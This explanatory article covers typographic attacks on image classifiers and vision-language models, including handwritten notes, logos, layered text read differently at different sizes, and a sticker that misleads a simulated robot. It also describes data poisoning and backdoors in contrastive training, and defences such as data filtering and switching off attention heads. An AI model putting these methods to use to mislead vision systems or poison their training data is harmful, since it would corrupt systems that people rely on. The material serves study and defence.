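# How misleading captions, wrong labels and image filters affect image classifiers

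## What can mislead an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as "clock", "taxi" or "tabby cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets from example pictures. Classifiers make mistakes for many ordinary reasons, such as poor light or an unusual camera angle. A good deal of research has examined a narrower group of causes: a word written in the scene, a false caption next to the picture, a wrong label or caption among the training examples, and a filter that changes how a picture looks without changing its subject.

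These causes can act either during training or after it. A misleading word on a wall is seen by a model whose weights are already fixed, so any harm is limited to that picture. A wrong label in the training data influences the weights themselves, so it can cause wrong answers about pictures that contain nothing misleading. Why either of them works depends on how a model gets from pixels to a class, and there are three common designs.

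### Learning from labelled pictures

The supervised classifier is the oldest of the three. Its makers collect pictures and have people label each one with a class from a fixed list. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The network takes a picture's pixel values and produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one.

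Training compares these probabilities with the label. The usual penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If "clock" got 70%, the penalty is 0.36; if it got 1%, the penalty is 4.6. A method called backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the penalty, and training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, repeating this many times over the collection. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the output of such a network as a conditional distribution of the label given the picture. The label may be wrong, and training does not check it against the picture. If a photograph of a clock is labelled "taxi", training raises the probability of "taxi" for that photograph.

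### Matching pictures with captions

Contrastive models replace the fixed list of classes with ordinary language. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called their cosine similarity, measures how well the picture and text match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

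In a training batch of *N* picture-text pairs, there are *N* × *N* ways to combine a picture with a text, but only *N* of them are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other *N*² − *N*. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. They had first tried to make the model produce the exact words of each caption, but it trained slowly, so they switched to the easier task of picking the right caption out of a batch.

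The loss works like this. For each picture, compute the probability of its own caption among all the captions in the batch. For each caption, compute the probability of its own picture among all the pictures. Take the negative logarithm of both and average over everything. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, lightly simplified:

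$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the *i*-th picture and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of its caption. Both have length one, so the product *x* · *y* equals their cosine similarity. The number *t* enlarges the differences between similarities before the softmax. It is the inverse of the temperature, and training adjusts it along with the weights. CLIP's training started at a temperature of 0.07, or a *t* of about 14, and capped *t* at 100.

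Each half of the formula is the supervised loss with the batch's captions or pictures in place of the classes. A wrong caption therefore does the same sort of damage as a wrong label. If a photograph of a clock is paired with a caption about a taxi, training moves the photograph's vector towards text about taxis. A less obvious error can occur when two photographs of clocks are in the same batch, because the loss treats the second one's caption as wrong for the first, although it may fit. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that other captions never match "usually noisy and imperfect". Their model, SigLIP, handles every combination of picture and caption as a separate yes-or-no question, which removes the sums over the batch but keeps that assumption.

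A trained contrastive model can classify pictures without any training on the classes in question, which is why people call the method zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, for instance "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. The model compares the picture's vector *x* with each of the *K* description vectors, multiplies the similarities by *t*, and applies the softmax:

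$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{t\,x\cdot y_k}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{t\,x\cdot y_l}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. SigLIP was trained on yes-or-no questions, but its users typically apply a softmax over the classes too, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on aligning image and text vectors.

At this step, a small change in similarity can reverse the classifier's answer. In an invented example, a picture of a clock has a similarity of 0.28 with the clock description and 0.24 with the taxi description, and *t* is 100. The softmax gives "clock" 98%. If something in the picture raises the similarity with "taxi" to 0.30 and leaves the other unchanged, "taxi" gets 88%.

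The choice of descriptions also matters. The probabilities always add up to one across the descriptions the user supplies, so "none of these" is a possible result only if the user includes it. Ambiguous wording can also cause errors. Radford and colleagues mention the class "boxer" from a collection of pet photographs, where a text encoder could just as easily link the word with an athlete as with a dog. Adding "a type of pet" to the description helps.

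### Putting a picture into a language model

A generative vision-language model takes a picture and a prompt and answers in words. "Vision-language model" (VLM) is the broad term for any model trained on pictures and text together, including contrastive models, though some authors use it only for contrastive models and call generative ones "large" VLMs. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and very simple generative model whose design is still recognisable in much newer systems.

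LLaVA has an image encoder, a connecting matrix and a language model. The encoder, taken directly from CLIP, divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. The matrix converts these vectors to the size and format of the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, join the words of the prompt in the language model's input, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the later Qwen2.5-VL models as entering the context like the embedding of any other token. A caption beside the picture therefore reaches the language model in the same sequence as the picture, and how much weight each gets depends on training.

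Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connecting matrix, using about 595,000 captioned pictures, until the language model could reproduce the captions from the visual tokens. In the second, they also trained the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures, so an error in a caption could carry over into the questions and answers.

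Newer models refine these parts. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder from the SigLIP family, a small network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, and a training stage that adjusts all the parts together. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a 12-billion-weight version with no separate encoder, which feeds raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. The other sizes in the family keep an encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, still say that most modern systems use a pretrained encoder. The encoder often comes from a contrastive model, whose weaknesses can carry over.

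A generative VLM can be used as a classifier by asking it to choose between labels. In *SCAM*, a collection of photographs of objects next to handwritten notes, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ask the model what entity the picture shows, offer options such as (a) "clock" and (b) "taxi", and tell it to answer with only the letter. For a contrastive model, they compare the picture's vector with the vectors of the same two words. Both procedures allow only two answers, the true one and the misleading one.

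### Where the misleading material sits

The table uses one picture, a wall clock, throughout.

| What misleads | When it acts | The clock example |
|---|---|---|
| Text inside the picture | When a trained model classifies | A note reading "taxi" hangs beside the clock |
| Text beside the picture | When a trained model classifies | The prompt includes the caption "A taxi waits at the kerb" |
| Wrong label | In training | The dataset files the photograph of the clock under "taxi" |
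| Wrong caption | In training | The photograph comes from a web page with the text "Our taxi to the airport" |
| Filter at test time | When a trained model classifies | A cartoon effect turns the clock into flat colours and thick outlines |
| Filter in training | In training | Nearly all the clock photographs have a sepia tint, and the other classes do not |

The last row is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label describes.

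The three designs differ in what can mislead them. Wrong labels and filters can mislead a supervised classifier, but a caption beside the picture cannot, because the classifier takes no text as input. A note inside the picture might mislead it, even though it never learned to read. Real taxis often have the word "taxi" on their roofs, so the classifier could learn to treat the shape of the letters as a sign of the class. Contrastive models are trained on captions, and the note reading "taxi" is the standard demonstration of how to fool them. Everything in the table can mislead generative VLMs, since they usually contain an encoder trained on captions and also take text as input when used.

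Any of these errors can happen by accident or by design. Intent hardly matters once the model is trained, because a note in the picture produces the same pixels whoever put it there. Researchers call it a typographic attack in either case. Intent matters much more with training data. Tired annotators and carelessly captioned web pages produce errors spread over many pictures, sometimes at random and sometimes in a pattern, as when people keep confusing two breeds of dog, whereas an attacker can aim all the bad examples at one result. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, study two forms of this deliberate insertion, which is known as data poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one specific picture, such as a photo of a clock, to be labelled "taxi", and adds copies of it to the training data with various captions about taxis. In a backdoor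 attack, the attacker puts a small pattern on many different pictures, gives them all taxi captions, and hopes that the trained model will answer "taxi" for any picture with that pattern. Collections scraped from the web make both attacks easier, because nobody reviews the pictures and captions before training.

Anyone who looks at the clock together with its note, caption, label or filter can notice it, and producing it takes no calculation using the network. The pixel perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues described are different, because an attacker computes them by searching for a tiny change that makes a network answer wrongly while the picture looks the same to a person.

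### How to measure the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is a model's accuracy on clean pictures minus its accuracy on the misleading versions. It is given in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 60% is a drop of 30 points, although the model has lost a third of its correct answers. For errors in training data, the comparison is between a model trained on clean data and one trained on flawed data, and both should be tested on the same clean pictures.

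A drop in accuracy reflects every new error, while the attack success rate counts only the cases in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. In a test with a note in the picture, the success rate is the share of pictures for which the model answers with the written word. Carlini and Terzis instead train 32 poisoned models and use the term for the share that give the target picture the attacker's label, so it is useful to check what a given rate is a share of. The number of possible answers also affects how the success rate relates to accuracy. If "clock" and "taxi" are the only options, every wrong answer is a success for the attacker, and the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy. With a thousand classes, the model may call the clock a barometer, which lowers the accuracy but does not raise the success rate.

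The distraction rate comes from Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, a set of questions that a model can answer from the picture alone or from a text alone, never from both. For questions about the picture it is

$$\frac{\text{questions right from the picture alone but wrong once the text is added}}{\text{questions right from the picture alone}}$$

and the same measure works the other way round, for questions about a text with an irrelevant picture added. The added material must be irrelevant, and it should not contradict the right answer. A caption about the history of the railway station is irrelevant to the question of what hangs on the wall. A caption that calls the clock a taxi is in conflict with the picture, and a test with such captions measures which of the two sources the model follows.

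The distraction rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when text is added. It differs from the drop in accuracy because added text sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from the picture alone. With a caption added, 8 of those 80 answers become wrong and 5 of the other 20 become right. The distraction rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, but accuracy falls only 3 points, from 80% to 77%. The denominator also varies between models because it includes only the questions each model answered correctly without the caption, so a weak model can have a low distraction rate and still get most of the questions wrong.

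## How often does a word written in the picture fool a model?

In March 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that a handwritten label could change how the company's CLIP model classified an object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons (the individual units of a network) that responded to one subject in very different forms. One reacted to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". Because text affected these neurons so strongly, the group put wrong handwritten labels on several common items, and CLIP's answer often changed. It classified an apple with a piece of paper reading "iPod" as an iPod, and according to Gizmodo, it was more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

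To measure how often such labels work, Goh and colleagues wrote a program that printed a piece of text at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They classified the pictures with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder. Without the text, the probe classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. With the word "trash" added, it classified 95.4% of them as "waste container", and with "shark", it classified 62.2% as "great white shark". Some text worked without naming the class. The probe classified 46.5% of the pictures as "Siamese cat" when the text was "meow", and 36.4% as "piggy bank" when it was a row of dollar signs.

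These rates are for text the group chose because it worked, and an arbitrary word would probably do worse. The group found the text either by looking at what individual neurons responded to or by trying short class names. It also used eight printed copies of the text, rather than a single note as on the apple. Still, the attack needs only pen and paper, as OpenAI noted in its announcement, *Multimodal neurons*.

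### 1,162 photographs with a note

Other researchers then collected real photographs of mislabelled objects, but the largest of these collections covered only 100 objects and 100 misleading words. Westerhoff and colleagues made SCAM to get more variety. It has 1,162 photographs, with 660 objects and 206 words or phrases. Nine people took the photographs with nine phones, in places such as homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it, such as "knife", "taxi" or "no left turn".

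The group made two edited copies of every photograph. In the first, they painted over the handwriting in the note's colour, leaving a blank note. In the second, they typed the same word onto the blank note in a standard font and in the colour of the original ink. The blank note is a good control because the object, the lighting and the note stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the writing.

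The group tested 99 contrastive models, each choosing between the object and the written word. When the note was blank, most models were right at least 97% of the time. Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed text lowered it by 36.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed text is a reliable substitute for handwriting, which matters because most research on these attacks uses typed text. Their counts support this with some qualifications. Among contrastive models that got over 90% right with blank notes, the handwritten word fooled the model in an average of 359 photographs, and the typed word also did so in 341 of those. The typed word fooled the model in another 154 photographs where the handwritten one had failed. A test with typed text will therefore find nearly all the pictures that handwriting would cause these models to get wrong, but it will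 overstate how many there are. For generative models, the totals are closer, at 325 photographs for handwriting and 297 for typed text, but both kinds of text fooled the model in only 201. Typed text therefore gives a fair estimate of the overall rate for generative models but is a poor guide to which pictures they will get wrong.

### How small a change is enough

SCAM's illustration is a clock with a note reading "taxi", to which a contrastive model gives 12.4% for "clock" and 87.6% for "taxi". With only two classes, the ratio of the probabilities depends on just the difference between the two similarities, *s*:

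$$\frac{p(\text{taxi})}{p(\text{clock})}=e^{\,t\,(s_{\text{taxi}}-s_{\text{clock}})}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives the difference. Westerhoff and colleagues do not state the value of *t* in their illustration. With CLIP's maximum of 100, the result is

$$s_{\text{taxi}}-s_{\text{clock}}=\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{0.876}{0.124}=\frac{1.955}{100}\approx 0.02$$

At this scale, each 0.01 of similarity multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. If the clock description had been ahead by the same 0.02, the model would have given "clock" a probability of 87.6%.

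Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores for pictures and text fall in a much narrower band. In *Not What You Asked For*, a study of a simulated household robot, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) compared the name of the target object with cut-out pictures of what the robot saw. The right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. The gap between a good match and a fairly similar wrong object was therefore about 0.03, similar to the difference in SCAM's example.

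SCAM's accuracy figures depend only on which of the two similarities is higher, not on the size of the gap. A model is counted as wrong whether the similarity for "taxi" is higher by 0.0001 or by 0.02.

### Why some contrastive models lose more than others

OpenAI's original CLIP models were among the worst in the test. The nine versions got between 32% and 61% right when the picture included a handwritten note, and eight of them scored below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two options. Eleven SigLIP models trained on Google's WebLI collection got between 81% and 90%.

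A contrastive model's accuracy on SCAM had no visible relationship with its number of weights. Accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture, but the photographs also differ in other ways, so the note's size may not be the full explanation.

Patch size also seems to matter. Most of the models use a vision transformer, which processes a picture in patches. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters better. The models in their main comparison also differ greatly in size, but their full results contain six pairs of base-sized models, one with 32-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches. Both models in each pair learned from the same collection. The model with larger patches did better by 6 to 21 points in five pairs, and worse by 5 points in the sixth, which used the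 LAION-400M collection.

SigLIP's advantage is harder to explain, because the SigLIP models in the test mostly learned from different data than the CLIP models. For models trained on the same data, Westerhoff and colleagues report an average of 75.8% for SigLIP and 69.0% for CLIP, but each average covers only two models. The smaller SigLIP and CLIP models had almost the same results (77.7% and 76.7%), so nearly all of the difference comes from the larger ones (73.9% and 61.4%).

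The strongest evidence concerns training data. The same team trained all the models in the next table, and each is a base-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. CommonPool, DataComp and LAION-2B are collections of pictures and captions from the web. The middle column shows how many picture-text pairs each model processed in training, inferred from what appears to be that number in the model's name.

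| Training data | Pairs processed | Accuracy with a handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, only captions that overlap with ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, only pictures that overlap with ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp, smaller version | 1 billion | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, only pairs that CLIP scored as a good match | 1 billion | 71.2% |
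| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| DataComp, larger version | 13 billion | 68.4% |

The models at the top and bottom of this table differ in amount of training as well as data, so the gap between them doesn't establish that CommonPool is a safer collection than LAION. The LAION-2B model had much more training, which may have given it more opportunity to learn to read. The two DataComp models are consistent with this explanation, since the one that processed more pairs did 12 points worse.

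The CommonPool models are easier to compare because they all processed about the same number of pairs. Choosing the pairs by their CLIP score lowered the result by 17.5 points compared with using no filter. The OpenAI CLIP model that did the scoring got only 40.1% on SCAM itself, and Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering passed this weakness on to the model trained on the chosen pairs.

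SCAM includes thirteen models that had very limited training, on the small and medium versions of CommonPool and DataComp. None of them lost more than a point of accuracy to the handwriting, probably because they had learned too little to read it. The six weakest were only 73% to 76% accurate even with a blank note. Excluding all thirteen raises the average loss from 26 points to about 30, which is a better estimate for a model that somebody might use.

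### Models hardened against other attacks

Some versions of CLIP, often called robust CLIP, have had extra training to resist pixel perturbations, the tiny calculated changes that Szegedy and colleagues described. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training also helps against written words. It compared 22 VLMs, including six robust CLIP models, four ordinary CLIP models and four SigLIP2 models (SigLIP's successor). The other eight were generative models, four each of PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2.

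The tests of written words used the 1,000 photographs in the older RTA-100 collection, which show real objects with misleading labels attached, and ImageNet pictures with wrong class names printed on them. Other tests used generated pictures of animals in odd situations and photographs that are hard to classify for other reasons. Besides classifying pictures, the models had to mark out objects in them and answer questions about them.

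The robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP both on RTA-100, where they got only 31.6% right, and on the hard photographs. SigLIP2 was the most reliable family in nearly every classification test, and its performance dropped the least in the other tasks. Printed words affected BLIP-2 comparatively little when it marked out objects, but it was poor at that task anyway.

SCAM partly checks these results, because Westerhoff and colleagues also ran their models on RTA-100. OpenAI's CLIP models scored between 30% and 51% there, and the first-generation SigLIP models trained on WebLI scored between 77% and 86%. Two groups using different procedures thus found the SigLIP family well ahead. Neither result shows whether that lead comes from the loss function or the training data. Jia and colleagues suggest the data, but they did not vary it separately.

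### Generative models

Westerhoff and colleagues ran the SCAM test on twelve generative VLMs as a multiple-choice question. They randomized whether the object was option (a) or (b), so that a preference for one letter could not affect the result. Fewer than 1% of the answers were in the wrong format. The table gives accuracy with a blank note and with the handwritten word.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Drop in points |
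|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
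| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The models were almost equally accurate when the notes were blank, but written words affected them very differently. Five of the smaller models lost between 39 and 59 points, while GPT-4o lost fewer than 3. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 points, which means it chose the written word in about one photograph in eleven, when the only other option was the object shown.

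All four LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder. That encoder got 33.9% on its own as a contrastive classifier, while the LLaVA model with the largest language model got 84.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that a larger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models were the best in their families, but the 12B Gemma lost more accuracy than the 4B one, and Llama 3.2 Vision lost twice as much as a LLaVA model with fewer than half as many weights. LLaVA's language models also come from several different families, so they differ in more than size.

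Replacing the encoder did not help when the group trained a small LLaVA model with a different one, which had scored 74.8% by itself. The new model scored 45.5% with handwritten notes, compared with 54.7% for the original, and 89.7% with blank notes, compared with 97.2%. They used only one small language model and did not tune the training, so this is weak evidence against better encoders in general, but it does show that an encoder's score on SCAM is not enough to predict how a generative model built on it will behave. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models not to get fooled by typographic attacks made almost no difference.

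The test's narrow design could affect all these numbers. SCAM makes models choose between two options, whereas a model asked to describe the scene freely might correctly report a clock with a note beside it. The prompts are also all in English. Both GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) have since had successors.

### Newer models and two layers of text

Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested several newer models on a related problem, but asked them to read text instead of naming an object. They made 300 pictures, each with two different phrases in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form the letters of one phrase, and soft shading forms the letters of the other. In the example that gives the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

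Ten people viewed the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and transcribed 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones without a mistake. Six models did the same task: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. When the prompt asked for all the text, they transcribed between 80.3% and 98.7% of the outlined phrases correctly and none of the shaded ones. When a second prompt said that there were two layers and explained how to look for each, the best result for the shaded phrases was 1%. The Gemini models began giving two answers for most pictures, but the second was usually an unrelated phrase. Sometimes a model found a few correct letters and filled in the rest with plausible ones.

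Reducing the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. Neither people nor models could read the thin outlines any more, and the models now transcribed between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded phrases. So the models could read the shading, and had failed only when sharper letters were on top of it.

Size can therefore decide which words a model reads, and many systems shrink pictures before the model receives them. Someone could design a picture in which a person sees both messages and the model reads only the one meant for it. İncidelen and colleagues used one style of lettering, so other fonts or stronger shading might give different results. Their experiment also had no object to classify, so it does not show how often these newer models would call a clock a taxi.

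### Logos and unrelated words

In SCAM, the word on the note is always the name of the wrong option, so a defender would know what kind of text to look for. "Meow" and the dollar signs had suggested in 2021 that other text could work too. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for words that do not match the wrong class but still push a model towards it, and for graphics, such as logos, that do the same. They explain that the web is full of branded pictures, from which models learn accidental associations between a symbol and whatever tends to appear with it.

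The attacks were tested on five datasets. Some words and graphics reinforced each other, and the combination succeeded in 100% of cases. Attacks found using one model also worked on others, with a success rate of up to 90%, so an attacker does not need access to the target model. Mentioning the symbols in the class descriptions reduced the success rate by at most 15%. All three numbers are best or worst cases from a deliberate search, so they should not be compared directly with SCAM's averages. A random logo on a random photograph would presumably succeed much less often.

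### A robot that picks up the sticker

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu used a simulated robot that has to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. They put a sticker printed with the object's name, such as "cup", on a surface along the robot's route, where the robot would see it before reaching the object itself.

The robot's standard software recognises objects with a detector that written words do not affect. Iranmanesh and Liu therefore added CLIP, to imitate other robots that rely on it. The original detector outlines each object, and CLIP compares the cut-out picture with the name of the target. If the highest similarity score is above 0.28, the program marks that object as the target on a three-dimensional map of the home. Raising this threshold could not make the robot safe, because real targets scored no higher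 than 0.30 and the stickers scored about the same.

Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, when it had to put the object down. The experiment used these 59 tasks, since a failure in any of the others might have had nothing to do with the sticker. With stickers added, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks, or 67.8%. In 37 cases it took the sticker. In the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the cut-out picture of the knife included the word behind it.

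In seven of the 40 errors, the robot delivered the wrong item to the right place. In the other 33, it carried the wrong item there but failed to put it down, as had also happened without the sticker. In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, explored for several seconds, and then returned to pick up the item because the map still mistakenly listed it as the target. When the attack failed, it was usually because the robot had not seen the text clearly.

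The 67.8% comes from a robot that its designers had deliberately made vulnerable, with stickers placed where it could see them well, so it is not an estimate of how often household robots would make this mistake. A sticker could also succeed more easily than a note in SCAM, because it only had to exceed a fixed threshold and did not have to beat the correct name for the same picture. The experiment adds an example of a misread word leading to a physical action, with no further check of the label. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest having the robot classify the object again just before grasping it, or requiring several views before a label goes on the map, but they did not test either idea.

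## Why do models follow the written word, and can this be repaired?

CLIP probably learned to read because reading makes it easier to match pictures with captions. Many web captions repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. Suppose a training batch contains 100 book covers. A model that can tell only that a picture shows a book has to spread its probability evenly over 100 captions, which gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that can also match the letters on the cover with the words of the title can find the right caption and bring the loss close to zero. Training with the contrastive loss strengthens any method that lowers the loss, whether that method is recognizing objects or reading text.

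If this explanation is right, such captions should be common in the training data, and a model trained without them should be harder to fool. Three groups looked into this in 2023.

### Captions that repeat the picture's words

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B. It found writing in 54.6% of them, and in 61% of those the caption shared at least one word with that writing. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% counting near matches to allow for recognition errors. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, checked 500 LAION pairs by hand. In about 40% of them, writing in the picture matched the caption, and in about 21% the writing was the only part of the picture that did.

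The way LAION's makers chose their pairs may have made such captions more common. They kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above roughly 0.28. To test how much the writing in the pictures affects this score, Lin and colleagues painted over it and scored the pictures again. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they painted over randomly placed areas instead. The words therefore added about 0.03 to the average score, more than the 0.02 gap between "taxi" and "clock" in SCAM's example.

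A CLIP filter thus favours pairs in which the caption repeats words written in the picture. This would explain why the CommonPool model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs did so much worse on SCAM than the one trained on unfiltered pairs. Lin and colleagues also examined Conceptual 12M, a collection made without CLIP. Among its pictures with writing, 16% of caption words appeared in the picture, compared with 28% in LAION-2B. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

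### Training without the words

In the most direct test, *Less is More* (2023), Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple trained CLIP models for the same number of steps on different versions of a collection of 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. About 40% of the pairs had writing in the picture. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on copies with a wrong class name printed at a random position. The wrong name was usually the class that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the right one, which made the test harder than using arbitrary words.

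| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, writing blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion without writing | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The wrong word lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 33 points, but that of the model trained on images without writing by only 2. The random sample of the same size shows that the smaller collection did not cause this difference. The result was similar for a larger model, which scored 41.5% after ordinary training and 74.6% after training without writing.

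Blurring the words in pictures helped much less than removing the pictures. This may be partly because the detection program can miss one word among several. Blurring then leaves that word readable, while the filter still discards the whole picture. Blurring also leaves the caption unchanged, so a book cover with a blurred title still has the title as its caption.

This experiment removed both the writing in the pictures and the captions that repeat it, and a model that has seen very little writing would struggle to read regardless of its captions. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by training small models on sets of three million pairs in which every picture contained writing. A model reached 19.3% on ImageNet when the captions shared no words with the pictures, close to the 20.4% for a random sample of LAION, but only 1.2% when every word of the caption appeared in the picture.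 So the repetition is mainly what stops a model from learning what objects look like. However, they measured reading with pictures of single words on blank backgrounds and did not test these models on objects with misleading notes.

Maini and colleagues found that removing every picture with writing discards useful ones. They added different kinds of picture-caption pairs to a base of 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures. Pictures that matched their captions only through writing lowered accuracy about as much as pictures with unrelated captions. Pictures that showed the object and contained its name helped as much as pictures without writing.

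The T-MARS filter masks the writing in each picture, scores the masked picture against its caption with CLIP, and discards the lowest-scoring half of the collection. The model then trains on the original, unmasked versions of the pictures that remain. On a pool of 64 million pairs, this raised one model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. But many of the remaining pictures still contain words from their captions, so a model can still lower its training loss by reading them. The experiments measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to misleading words, which might improve much less than it would with Apple's stricter filter.

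### The path from the letters to the picture's vector

Retraining a large model is expensive, so other researchers have looked for the parts of a trained model that pass on information about written words. CLIP's vision transformer has a token (a vector) for each image patch and a summary token, usually called the class token, which becomes the vector that CLIP compares with text. Every layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head calculates weights over all the tokens and uses them to mix in information from the others. Information about the picture can reach the summary token only through these heads.

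Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, printed wrong class names on pictures from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. After each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to predict in the early layers, but accuracy rose steeply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end in every model. The attention heads produced these gains, while the other main part of each layer tended to reduce them. The group therefore searched among the heads, as follows:

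1. Print text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contain little other writing. For each head, measure how much of the summary token's attention to the picture goes to the patches with text.
2. Rank the heads by this score and try switching them off one at a time, starting from the top. Leave a head on if switching it off does not improve accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
3. Stop when the next useful head would bring the loss on clean pictures to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

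The score of head *h* is

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,j}(x)}{\sum_{j}A_{h,j}(x)}$$

where *A<sub>h,j</sub>*(*x*) is the weight that the head gives to patch *j* of picture *x* when it updates the summary token. Dividing the sum by the number of pictures gives the average share of attention that goes to the text. The text filled the bottom two rows of patches, so in a model with 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would average 14%. Most heads showed no preference for the text. In the base-sized model, the few with very high scores were all in the second half, just before the layers where the printed word became easy to predict.

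Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the summary token to zero, while the patch tokens still receive the head's output. The procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most 10% of the heads in any model.

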